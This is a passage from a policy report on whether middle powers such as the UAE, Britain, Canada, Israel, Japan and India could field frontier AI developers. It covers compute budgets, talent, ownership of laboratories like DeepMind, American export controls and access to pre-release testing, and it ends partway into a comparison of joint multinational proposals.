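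The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. *Falcon-H1R*, from January 2026, is a hybrid design meant to reason well without much extra computation for each answer. That is a useful research goal, but it differs from training the largest possible model.

### Could money buy a research base?

K2 Horizon shows how much recruitment can achieve. The model matched the best one from South Korea, which has a much larger technology industry, sixteen months after MBZUAI set up the institute. The institute's founder, Eric Xing, is also the university's president. One of its laboratories is in Silicon Valley, where it can hire people who would not move to Abu Dhabi, but staff there are subject to American law and can leave for OpenAI or Anthropic without relocating. The war has made hiring in the Gulf harder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues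 note that some data-centre developers there have changed their in-person work rules because of the danger, and that employers may have to add hazard pay.

Matching Motif 3 is also easier than advancing the frontier, because the institute could learn from models that were already better than its own. K2 Horizon's results don't show that the institute could make progress at the frontier without such models, though it has never had the compute to try.

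Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host data centres will shape who controls AI and what values it contains. The argument is convincing for the United States, where the government also has authority over the companies that train the models, but much weaker for the Emirates. G42 can own the buildings and the chips, but OpenAI decides in San Francisco what its models learn, and the American government can restrict who uses those models, as it did with Anthropic's in June. Semafor reports that Saudi Arabia wants to become the world's third-largest AI hub, which it could do without having a frontier developer.

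The Emirates could afford to try for more. If G42 lent the institute one of the two 100-megawatt buildings for three months, it would lose about $600 million in rent, based on Carnegie's estimate of revenue. That is a tiny fraction of the $1.4 trillion the Emirates have promised to invest in the United States. In that time, the building would supply about three times the compute needed to reach SB 53's threshold. The Emirates would still have to find researchers who could use it well, and persuade Washington to let chips approved for a partnership with American companies train a rival to those companies' models.

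## Britain, Canada and Israel

Unlike the Gulf states, which are buying computing power and then looking for people who can use it, Britain, Canada and Israel started with expertise. They trained many of the researchers behind modern AI, but American companies bought the best-known firms or hired their founders.

### Who controls Google DeepMind

A commentary for RUSI calls London-based Google DeepMind the only leading Western frontier laboratory outside the United States. An October 2026 news report in the Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, describes Britain as home to no major AI developer, apparently because DeepMind's owner is American. The commentary goes by the laboratory's location, but ownership matters more in judging whether a country could become a third centre.

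Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for £400 million. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, notes that the British government made no formal statement about the sale. Two of the founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, later tried to separate DeepMind from Google. According to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, whose account appears in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), they persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion for an independent DeepMind. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, without success.

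Even as an independent company, DeepMind might not have stayed at the frontier. Google has said it will invest as much as $205 billion in 2026, and Hoffman's pledge would cover about two days of spending at that rate. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge University sees a pattern that could recur, in which British researchers do excellent work, cannot find the infrastructure at home to expand it, and sell to a foreign company, leaving Britain with influence but no control.

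Since then, control has moved further from London. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian laboratory, in 2023, but researchers stayed on both continents, which complicated decisions. In August 2026 Hassabis handed the day-to-day running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to California earlier that year. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding project, has moved there too. According to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Kavukcuoglu now oversees the Gemini models and frontier research and reports to Google's chief executive.

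Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thinks the reorganisation means little, because Kavukcuoglu was already in charge day to day. If so, London had lost control of Gemini before Google announced the change.

Hassabis remains in London as DeepMind's chair, and Google says the city is still an important hub. DeepMind is known for scientific models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and Google DeepMind (2025) promised to open an automated laboratory for materials research in Britain in 2026. But most of the people who direct Gemini are now in California.

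### Which government could restrict DeepMind's models

In *The Two Empires of AI*, Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, and the technology entrepreneur Christopher Ahlberg argue that American export controls would apply to DeepMind in a crisis. They say that although DeepMind is based in London, control over it lies with its owner, Google, in California.

The order Anthropic received in June 2026 supports them, since it covered even the company's own foreign employees. American rules have long treated giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. If Google received a similar order, its British staff in London, presumably including Hassabis, could lose access to a model they had helped to build.

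The legal basis for such an order is disputed. The Commerce Department relied on rules about foreign military intelligence, which the regulations tie to particular countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that nobody had previously used these rules to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide, and that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had gone to court. A lawsuit takes months, but Anthropic switched off its models on the evening of the order.

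Washington would have good reason to exempt DeepMind's researchers, since locking them out would slow down Google, an American company. But an exemption for Google's employees would not necessarily help the British government or other users of the model in Britain.

### Whether Britain could take control in a crisis

Britain has some legal powers over technology companies and is considering more, but they are mainly powers to block, inspect or shut down. The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers stop deals in 17 sensitive sectors, including minority stakes and transfers of intellectual property as well as takeovers (Trachet, *How geopolitics is influencing investment*). The Act might give ministers some say if Google sold DeepMind or moved its British assets abroad. But it came into force eight years after Google bought DeepMind, and it is hard to see how ministers could use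 it to undo the sale.

The government also tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026 that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever they are, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The official explanation, reported in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is narrower. The stated aim is to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed going further by letting ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, as set out in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*.

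A shutdown power could protect Britain from a dangerous model, but it would not restore lost access to a useful one. If ministers went further and seized DeepMind's offices, they would get the building, some unpublished research and the help of any staff who wanted to stay. But Gemini runs in Google's data centres, mostly in other countries, and Google could cut off the London office within minutes. Even if the government obtained a copy of the model, it would need far more chips than it owns to train a competitive successor.

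The United States could also retaliate. An adviser at the Chartered Institute for IT told Martin (2026), in *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick*, that Britain's health service, defence ministry, tax office, police and courts all depend on Amazon's cloud. Confiscating Google's property could put those services at risk, and the laboratory Britain obtained would no longer be at the frontier.

A negotiated guarantee looks more realistic. Britain already has a memorandum with DeepMind, but it is mainly about cooperation. Under it, DeepMind "may offer engineering expertise" for public services and undertakes to support a technology deal between Britain and the United States (UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*). A promise from Google to keep British users connected would be more useful, though a US order would override it.

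### What Britain is paying for

The British government is not trying to build a frontier model of its own. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said AI sovereignty did not mean going it alone. She wanted Britain to become indispensable in a few technologies and promised a plan for AI hardware (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*).

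Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays a Financial Times report, puts British funding at £1.1 billion for equipment and £500 million for a Sovereign AI fund. At the price Mistral paid in February, the £1.1 billion would buy roughly 24,000 chips, about as many as Europe's most powerful AI supercomputer has. Those chips would be very useful for universities and start-ups, but £1.1 billion is less than half of what South Korea has budgeted for its frontier programme.

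Private projects have not filled the gap. OpenAI shelved a British data centre even as it and Anthropic were expanding their London offices, according to The National's *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (2026). OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation. The Essex site of a supercomputer due to start operating in 2026 was still a scaffolding yard that spring.

The Sovereign AI fund invests like a venture capital firm. In May it bought into Isomorphic Labs, a London company that Hassabis founded to design medicines with AI (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*). Isomorphic is a spin-off from Google (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). More than a third of the companies the fund backs are American-owned, according to official disclosures obtained by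 Darling (*Who owns the future?*, 2026). Calling the investments "sovereign" is therefore an exaggeration, but they may still be sensible if they keep scientists and laboratories in Britain.

After the June suspension, the government ordered an urgent estimate of what losing access to new American models would cost. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode slightly encouraging because Anthropic could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans too. That protection may not last, because companies can learn to check nationality. In late June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

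### The AI Security Institute

Britain has more influence over frontier models through testing than through building. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, often before release. This gives British ministers early warning of what a model can do, which few other governments have. In April 2026 the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall said many other countries then wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

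This access depends on American consent. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, and said no organisation outside the United States had it. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, although the institute had tested another, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior American official who justified the policy by saying "they're American companies".

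On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again get the most powerful models before release. He had lobbied for this and partly credited a summit with King Charles III, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about that reliance.

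The quick reversal suggests that Washington values the institute's work, or at least its relationship with London. The British government has since promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for better tests but does not require any developer to submit a model.

Parliament could create such an obligation. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Developers might leave the British market rather than comply. Roa Powell, of the think tank IPPR, told Martin that technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw from countries that regulate them. A country with its own frontier developer could more easily ignore that threat.

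### Canada

#### From deep learning to Cohere

Canada's lead in research began when most computer scientists had given up on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal kept working on them, partly with Canadian public money. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest with a network they trained on two Nvidia graphics cards. Google bought their small company the following year, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco.

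In 2012, a good university department could lead the field with two graphics cards. A decade later, a leading model needed thousands of chips and investors who would accept years of losses, and Canada had far fewer of both than California. This is probably the main reason Canadian research did not produce a frontier developer. Public research institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton still do excellent work, but anyone can use what they publish.

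Cohere is the closest Canada has come to having a frontier AI developer. Researchers in Toronto founded it in 2019 after working at Google Brain. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cohere sells models and applications to businesses, some jointly with the German software company SAP. It has struggled to keep pace with American developers, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*. Mistral's Large 4 scored highest among models from outside the United States and China in the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, so any Cohere model included must have scored lower.

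#### The deal with Aleph Alpha

Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced their deal on 24 April 2026 as a transatlantic partnership. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha. It committed $600 million in financing to the combined business and agreed to lead Cohere's next funding round.

The Canadian government also awarded Cohere C$240 million towards a Canadian data centre, on which the company planned to spend C$725 million, or roughly US$500 million, according to *Canada forges deals with Europe in search for new AI allies* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2025). If Cohere spent that US$500 million and all of Schwarz Group's money on chips at the same price per chip as Mistral, it would have about 18,000, only a few thousand more than Mistral financed with a single loan.

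The deal to combine Cohere and Aleph Alpha makes most sense as a way to increase sales. Cohere gets access to German customers who want a supplier from outside the United States, and Aleph Alpha's owners get a share in a company that still trains large models. Neither firm was close to the frontier, and the combined company is not close either.

#### The alliance with Germany

The two governments had begun cooperating before the companies did. On 14 February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which they want to extend to other "trusted partners". They agreed to work together on secure computing infrastructure, research and its commercial use, and training. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) gives no budget and does not mention a joint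 frontier model. It names one possible partner, LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop AI systems that are safe by design. In December LawZero chose someone to lead an expansion into Berlin.

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has said that Canada and Europe are each too small to compete alone. The alliance lets officials plan a larger effort, but it has not yet committed either country to fund one. The European Union would also like Canada to join EuroHPC, which would connect Canadian researchers to European supercomputers. Membership would probably help Canadian developers more than the alliance in the short term, though EuroHPC's machines are small by frontier standards.

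### Israel

Israel has strong universities and a large technology industry for its size, but foreign companies own many of its most important AI laboratories. The best example is Mellanox, which Nvidia bought in 2020 for about $7 billion. Mellanox's networking equipment lets thousands of chips work together on one model. Israeli engineers therefore help build the clusters that others use to train frontier models, while Nvidia decides, within American export rules, who can buy the equipment.

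AI21 Labs, near Tel Aviv, has trained its own large language models since the early 2020s. Goldman reported in April 2026 that it was exploring "strategic options", which often means looking for a buyer. Israel is also connected to frontier research through Sutskever, who grew up partly there and co-founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The company has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, but it is American, so the Israeli government would find its work about as hard to control as Britain finds DeepMind's.

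### Would expatriate researchers come home?

Supporters of national AI projects often hope that researchers who left for California will return to work on them. China's experience gives this hope some support. The think tank MacroPolo sampled leading authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. In the 2022 sample, 47% had taken their first degree in China. The share working in China rose from 11% to 28% between the two samples, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%.

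These figures show where people worked, not how many had returned. Much of the Chinese increase may come from graduates who never left. China also had large companies that could give them jobs and chips, and Canada and Israel mostly lack such companies. Stanford HAI found that far fewer AI researchers now move to the United States, but this doesn't show how many are returning either, since the drop could come from people staying in cities such as Toronto.

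South Korea's experience is more discouraging. Only one of its five teams accepted the government's money for recruiting researchers from abroad. The $1.4 million per team may have been too little, since American laboratories can offer more than that to one person, or the teams may have doubted that anyone good would come.

Larger investments can at least keep researchers in the country. David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers in London, left the company in 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round, more than the British government's whole Sovereign AI fund. But other Google researchers went to Anthropic and OpenAI, where they could work on the leading models and expect to make a fortune when the companies went public.

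Politics could push researchers away from the United States or towards it. Axios reports in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) that several Google employees said they had resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon in April. Some people like them might welcome a non-American employer. Export controls on models could have a similar effect on foreigners in California if they lost access to their own company's work. But Key (2026) warns in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that such controls could also discourage American companies from hiring in London and speed up the brain drain, because ambitious researchers would want to be where they could use the best models.

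What Motif's small team achieved in South Korea suggests that a national project might not need many returnees. But a frontier laboratory needs far more staff than Motif, including people who have already run very large training runs, nearly all of whom work for the leading companies. Before resigning, they would want to know how many chips the project had, so a government hoping to recruit them would have to secure the computing power first.

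## Japan and India

Japan and India have large economies and several AI developers that foreign companies have not bought, and both governments are funding more. But neither government is mainly trying to build the best general-purpose model. Japan's largest project is to develop AI for robots and factories, while India's programme mostly gives start-ups cheap access to chips. The most ambitious plans for general-purpose models come from two private companies, Sakana AI in Tokyo and Sarvam AI in Bengaluru.

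### Noetra

SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda launched Noetra in April 2026 to build a Japanese model for "physical AI". It planned to hire about 100 engineers and train a model with a trillion parameters, according to Particle.news' *Japan’s Tech Giants Launch ‘Physical AI’ Venture to Build Trillion-Parameter Models*. Full-scale work began in July. By then 44 companies and organisations had invested, including the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, Nippon Steel and Japan's three largest banks. Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* sets out three stages:

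- from the financial year ending in March 2027, a reasoning model with good Japanese
- by fiscal 2028, a model that handles text, images, video and audio together
- by fiscal 2030, a model that understands space and the physical properties of objects

Noetra will start on chips that Japanese providers already operate. It also plans its own cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, with construction starting in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. The cluster will have 140 megawatts of capacity, according to NVIDIA (2026).

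The research firm IDC (2026) expects the cluster to have at least 30 times the 8-bit computing power of ABCI 3.0, Japan's leading public AI supercomputer. ABCI 3.0 has about 6,000 H200 chips, which match the H100 in peak arithmetic, so Noetra would have the equivalent of at least 180,000 H100s. That is more than twice the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger and about a sixth of what SpaceX's Colossus 2 has now. The cluster could reach SB 53's compute threshold in a little over two weeks. But if the compute used for leading models keeps growing fourfold a year, those models will use about eight times as much as today's by the time the cluster opens.

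Japan's economy ministry supports Noetra through its FRONTia Project, which commits one trillion yen (roughly $6 billion), including 387 billion yen in the first year. This is far more than South Korea's government has budgeted for its frontier programme, though Japan is spreading the money over five years. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* notes that nobody has disclosed the cluster's cost. At the price per chip in South Korea's budget, the cluster would cost nearly $8 billion, so Noetra's shareholders or lenders would probably have to pay for part of it.

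IDC calls the arrangement "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence" because Nvidia is supplying the whole system. However, Noetra plans to share its models' weights with other Japanese developers, according to IT-Online's *Japan, Nvidia launch world’s first national AI infrastructure* (2026), so the money should help more than one company.

The ministry's formal name for the project refers to models for "AI Robotics and Physical AI". Japan's stated policy is therefore to build a good national model for general reasoning first, then specialise it for industry.

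### Whether factory data gives Japan an advantage

The argument for starting with robots is that Japan has data American laboratories cannot collect from the web. Language models learned mostly from text anyone could download, but a robot that assembles gearboxes needs records of physical work, such as how hard a gripper presses or how a machinist corrects a drifting lathe. Japanese manufacturers have decades of experience with such work. If they let only a Japanese developer use their records, a foreign competitor could not train on them, even with ten times as many chips.

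Noetra's backers make versions of this argument. SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, said that industrial data would be a key source of competitive strength and that companies must be able to use it securely within Japan. NEC's chief executive, Takayuki Morita, wants to turn Japan's know-how and "high-quality physical data" into value.

One objection is that China is already ahead. It accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If the useful data comes from robots at work, Chinese developers can draw on far more of it, and they already have stronger models to train with it.

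Counting robots somewhat exaggerates China's advantage. A robot arm that makes the same weld all day produces plenty of records but very little that a model can learn from, and Japanese factories may have better data on difficult jobs. Japan also makes many of the robots that other countries install, but a Chinese factory has no obvious reason to send its data to the manufacturer.

Noetra's more immediate problem may be getting data from its own investors. Fanuc and Yaskawa compete with each other in robots, and three other investors, DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak, compete in machine tools. The data that would help Noetra most may be the data each company wants to keep from its competitors. The launch announcement mentions secure use of industrial data but does not commit any investor to contribute its own.

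Even if the argument is right, it mainly shows that Japan could lead in robots. Factory records are unlikely to help a model find software flaws, the ability that made the June suspension so worrying for other governments.

### Preferred Networks and the public institutes

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that is lending engineers to Noetra, trains its PLaMo models from scratch. In June 2026 it released PLaMo 3.0 Prime, the first Japanese model trained from scratch to have a reasoning mode, according to *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime* (Morishige, 2026). The company's newest models are small and specialised.

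PLaMo 3.0 Fin, from November, has 8 billion parameters and extra training on Japanese finance. FinWave Japan's *Preferred Networks、金融特化の小規模言語モデルPLaMo 3.0 Finを公開* (2026) gives its average on a Japanese test of financial knowledge:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 60.1 |
| PLaMo 3.0 Fin | Preferred Networks | 55.8 |
| PLaMo's base model | Preferred Networks | 48.0 |
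| Gemma 4 E4B | Google | 45.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 43.0 |

Qwen, a general-purpose model of about the same size, did better on Japanese finance than PLaMo 3.0 Fin, a Japanese finance model. But PLaMo 3.0 Fin beat Qwen by 14 points on questions for securities salespeople, which cover Japan's own rules and practices. A national model therefore seems to help most where the knowledge is very local. Preferred Networks ran one of the three training stages on MN-Core 2, a chip it designed itself. This is only a small exception to Japan's dependence on Nvidia, because the other two stages used Nvidia H100s.

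Japan has done better in translation. Preferred Networks says its October model translates Japanese as accurately as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Mynavi News' *国産AI翻訳サービス「PLaMo翻訳」に大型アップデート。53言語対応、翻訳モデルはオープンウェイトとして公開へ* (2026). The company published the weights in November, in sizes from 0.8 billion to 31 billion parameters. It has shown the smallest model running offline on a phone, as Mynavi News' *翻訳AI「PLaMo 3 Translate」の重み公開。最小0.8Bモデルも用意、GGUF、MLX形式も選択可能* (2026) reports. A country does not need a frontier developer to get frontier quality on a single well-defined task.

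Two public institutes also train models from scratch. NICT has built a 208-billion-parameter model specialised in Japanese, according to a project summary from ABCI. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) trained its LLM-jp-4 models on about 12 trillion tokens. The institute reports in *約12兆トークンの良質なコーパスで学習した新たな国産LLM「LLM-jp-4 8Bモデル」「LLM-jp-4 32B-A3Bモデル」をオープンソースライセンスで公開* (2026) that they beat GPT-4o on some tests. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so the models were roughly two years behind on those tests.

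### Sakana AI

Former Google researchers founded Sakana AI in 2023, and for three years it got good results without training a large model of its own. Its Fugu Ultra system passes each task to other developers' models and combines their work. The company's *Sakana Fugu* says the system performs about as well as Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, "without the risk of export controls".

The second claim is too strong. Fugu launched ten days after Washington suspended access to Fable 5, and a system that can switch suppliers would have coped well with losing one model. But Fugu also uses American models, as Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina* notes. If the US government restricted all of them at once, Fugu would have to rely on open-weight models, and its performance would presumably drop.

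Sakana announced on 26 October that it will now train its own model from scratch, called Sawara and designed for AI agents. It planned to start training a small version in December and publish the weights in spring 2027, according to HeadTopics' *Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始*. A later version would have several hundred billion parameters or more. Sakana argues that leading laboratories use most of their compute on experiments rather than the final training run, so a small team that chooses its experiments well can manage with fewer chips.

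Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said in late November that foundation models lose value faster than almost any other asset, but that training one from scratch has become affordable (More, in *Nvidia-backed Sakana AI CEO warns foundation models losing value*). Sakana can build a good model cheaply because others have already worked out how, and its model will soon be worth much less for the same reason. The company raised about $400 million in its 2024 and 2025 funding rounds, enough to pay for a model like South Korea's Motif 3 many times over but not for a new frontier model every year.

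Sakana's public-sector customers have reasons to want Sawara even if it is not the best model. Realtid reports that they often ask to inspect the training data and install the system on their own machines. In July Sakana signed a research agreement with Japan's defence ministry on analysing information from different sources.

### What Japan would have to change

Japan would first have to ask Noetra, or another developer, to build the best general-purpose model it could, including for coding and cyber defence. The developer would need a large cluster well before June 2028, newer chips every year or two after that, and a permanent team. Many of Noetra's engineers are on loan from its shareholders and research institutes. This spreads know-how around Japanese industry but makes it harder to keep a team together through several generations of models.

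Japan's large companies could afford to spend much more than the government's trillion yen, and the country's strength in chip materials and equipment may help it get the GPUs. But some of these companies have commitments elsewhere. SoftBank's parent company is OpenAI's partner in Stargate, and if Noetra reached the frontier, it would compete with OpenAI.

### The IndiaAI Mission

India's government puts wide adoption first. According to Systemiq's *Scaling India’s Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026), the government's Economic Survey for 2026 describes a "frugal AI" path that prioritises applications and efficient use of computing over compute-intensive frontier models. The government also wants good national models. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), published during the New Delhi AI summit in February, says such models should learn from Indian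 languages and local data.

The main programme for both aims is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024. It has 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or roughly $1.1 billion, over five years. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* gives the breakdown:

| Component | Budget (crore rupees) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563 | 44% |
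| Foundation models | 1,971 | 19% |
| Start-up financing | 1,943 | 19% |
| Skills | 883 | 9% |
| Applications | 689 | 7% |
| Datasets | 200 | 2% |
| Overheads | 103 | 1% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

The government has spent much less than this suggests. It spent 19 crore in the first year, cut the second year's budget from 2,000 crore to 800, and allocated 1,000 for the third. Even if it spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of the five-year budget after three years.

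#### Idle chips

Private companies own and install most of the chips available through the Mission, and the government subsidises what start-ups and universities pay to use them. By June 2026 the companies had made more than 45,000 GPUs available, up from about 38,000 in March. That total includes chips weaker than the H100, such as Intel's Gaudi 2, so it represents less computing power than the same number of H100s would. The first bidding round provided about 14,400 H100s and H200s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). These belong to several companies, and even if they were all in one building, they would need nearly seven months to reach SB 53's threshold.

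Most of the GPUs seem to be idle. The research firm Rhodium Group, cited by Financial Express, says nearly 80% are unused, and a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was not enough demand in India. By July the government had granted 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep 45,000 GPUs busy for less than nine days. A single team using all those hours on H100s would reach about an eighth of the threshold.

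Rhodium gives several explanations. India's big IT companies deploy AI services for clients around the world and prefer global clouds. Few start-ups train models, and most of the AI products Indians use are foreign and run abroad. Indian AI start-ups are also short of capital, having raised only $1.3 billion last year.

The government is likely to encourage the providers to sell their spare capacity to customers anywhere. It will also buy five years of computing time in advance on the next 10,000 GPUs and pass it on to applicants. This should keep the providers in business, but it does not create developers who want to train large models.

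Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that India spends too much on chips, because computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, whereas nobody else will collect good data in its 22 official languages and hundreds of others. The idle GPUs are evidence for his view, and 2% for datasets looks low. But computing gets cheaper only for a fixed level of capability. A developer that wants to stay near the frontier has to buy more of it each year, so Sahdev's advice is better suited to the frugal path than to catching up.

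### Sarvam and other Indian developers

Sarvam AI used the subsidised GPUs to train Sarvam 105B from scratch. In April 2026 the model scored 18 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), while gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI open-weight model of similar size, scored 33. Sarvam 105B completed only 1.5% of a set of difficult tasks in a computer terminal.

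Sarvam released an updated version of its 105B model on 22 November. It averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, according to figures in The Free Press Journal's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 66.3. These are the two companies' small, cheap models, and Sarvam presents the update as a competitor in that class. Sarvam's model costs less than a fifth as much to use as Google's and can run on a single workstation card. For a country that wants hundreds of millions of people to use AI in their own languages, that may matter more than a high place on the index.

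The government unveiled three more models in November. The largest, EKA-1 from Socket AI, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. Even if it uses every parameter for each token, the rule of thumb gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ training operations, slightly more than for Motif 3. Officials emphasise that the models can run in secure, offline systems.

Sarvam and BharatGen, a government-funded consortium led by the technology institute IIT Bombay, are each building a larger model with a trillion parameters. Sarvam's will cost $150–200 million and is meant to compete in coding, cybersecurity and science, according to Mint's *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar*. That is at least ten times what Motif 3's compute cost, though Sarvam's figure also covers data and research. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how good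 a model will be. Mistral Large 4 also has about a trillion, and five Chinese open models beat it.

Sarvam announced the model in July and promised it within six months. In October its co-founder Pratyush Kumar gave February 2027 as the date, but also said that the company was still setting up the GPUs and that training would take three to four months. So February is possible only if the cluster was ready by about early November.

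Sarvam has to earn money. Like Mistral, it now runs open-weight models from other developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, for its customers. It does this on GPUs it obtained without state support. Critics say this departs from its purpose of building Indian models. Kumar replies that running models brings in revenue while building them uses up capital, and that Indian businesses want their data to stay in the country.

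### Who will use India's new data centres

India had about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in March 2026, according to Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*. Its largest conglomerates plan to add several times that. Reliance is building a campus at Jamnagar with a planned 3 gigawatts, and the first 120 megawatts were due in the second half of 2026, according to Multibagg AI. Adani has committed $100 billion to 5 gigawatts by 2035.

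Foreign companies will probably use much of this capacity. Meta is an anchor tenant for Reliance, according to Enki AI. By Rhodium's count, large cloud companies already lease roughly 60% of India's data-centre capacity, and less than 13% is at sites used only by Indian organisations. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thinks it is too early to see the investments as signs of an AI revolution in India, but expects cheaper local computing to help hospitals, farms and banks adopt AI.

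The first part of the Jamnagar campus alone would have almost as much power as Noetra's whole cluster. So if Reliance finishes it on schedule, India could have a building large enough for frontier training well before Japan does. It is much less certain that India will also get the chips and a developer able to use all that capacity for training.

### What India would have to change

The Indian government would have to fund one or two large training clusters instead of small grants to hundreds of projects. The Mission's budget for this year could pay for the computing time for one training run that reaches SB 53's threshold. At about 140 rupees an hour, the lowest price companies bid for an H100, that time would cost roughly 980 crore rupees, a little less than the budget. But this includes nothing for experiments or failed attempts, so India would need a much larger budget and would actually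 have to spend it.

India would also need to keep more of its researchers. In MacroPolo's 2022 sample of leading AI authors, only about a fifth of those with a first degree from India still worked there. Sarvam is opening an office in the United States to attract researchers of Indian origin back, according to DoNews' *印度Sarvam AI宣布研发万亿参数AI模型* (2026). The office makes hiring easier because people can join an Indian company without leaving California, but it does not by itself bring researchers back to India. In November, Sarvam recruited the head of Google Cloud in India as its president, but to run its business rather than its research.

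## A joint project by several middle powers

None of the countries described so far is spending enough alone to keep a developer at the frontier, so some researchers propose that several of them pay for one together. Training suits this arrangement because it costs the same whether ten million people use the finished model or a billion. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI blog, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Each country could pay its own running costs.

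*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) makes the fullest argument that a joint project is feasible. The paper comes from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio. It argues that "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable AI resources but not enough to stay at the frontier alone, could build frontier models together. In June 2026, days after Washington suspended access to Fable 5, Leicht worked out what a serious attempt would require. In September, Brookings proposed that middle powers pool only some layers of the technology.

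| | Abecassis and colleagues | Leicht | Brookings |
|---|---|---|---|
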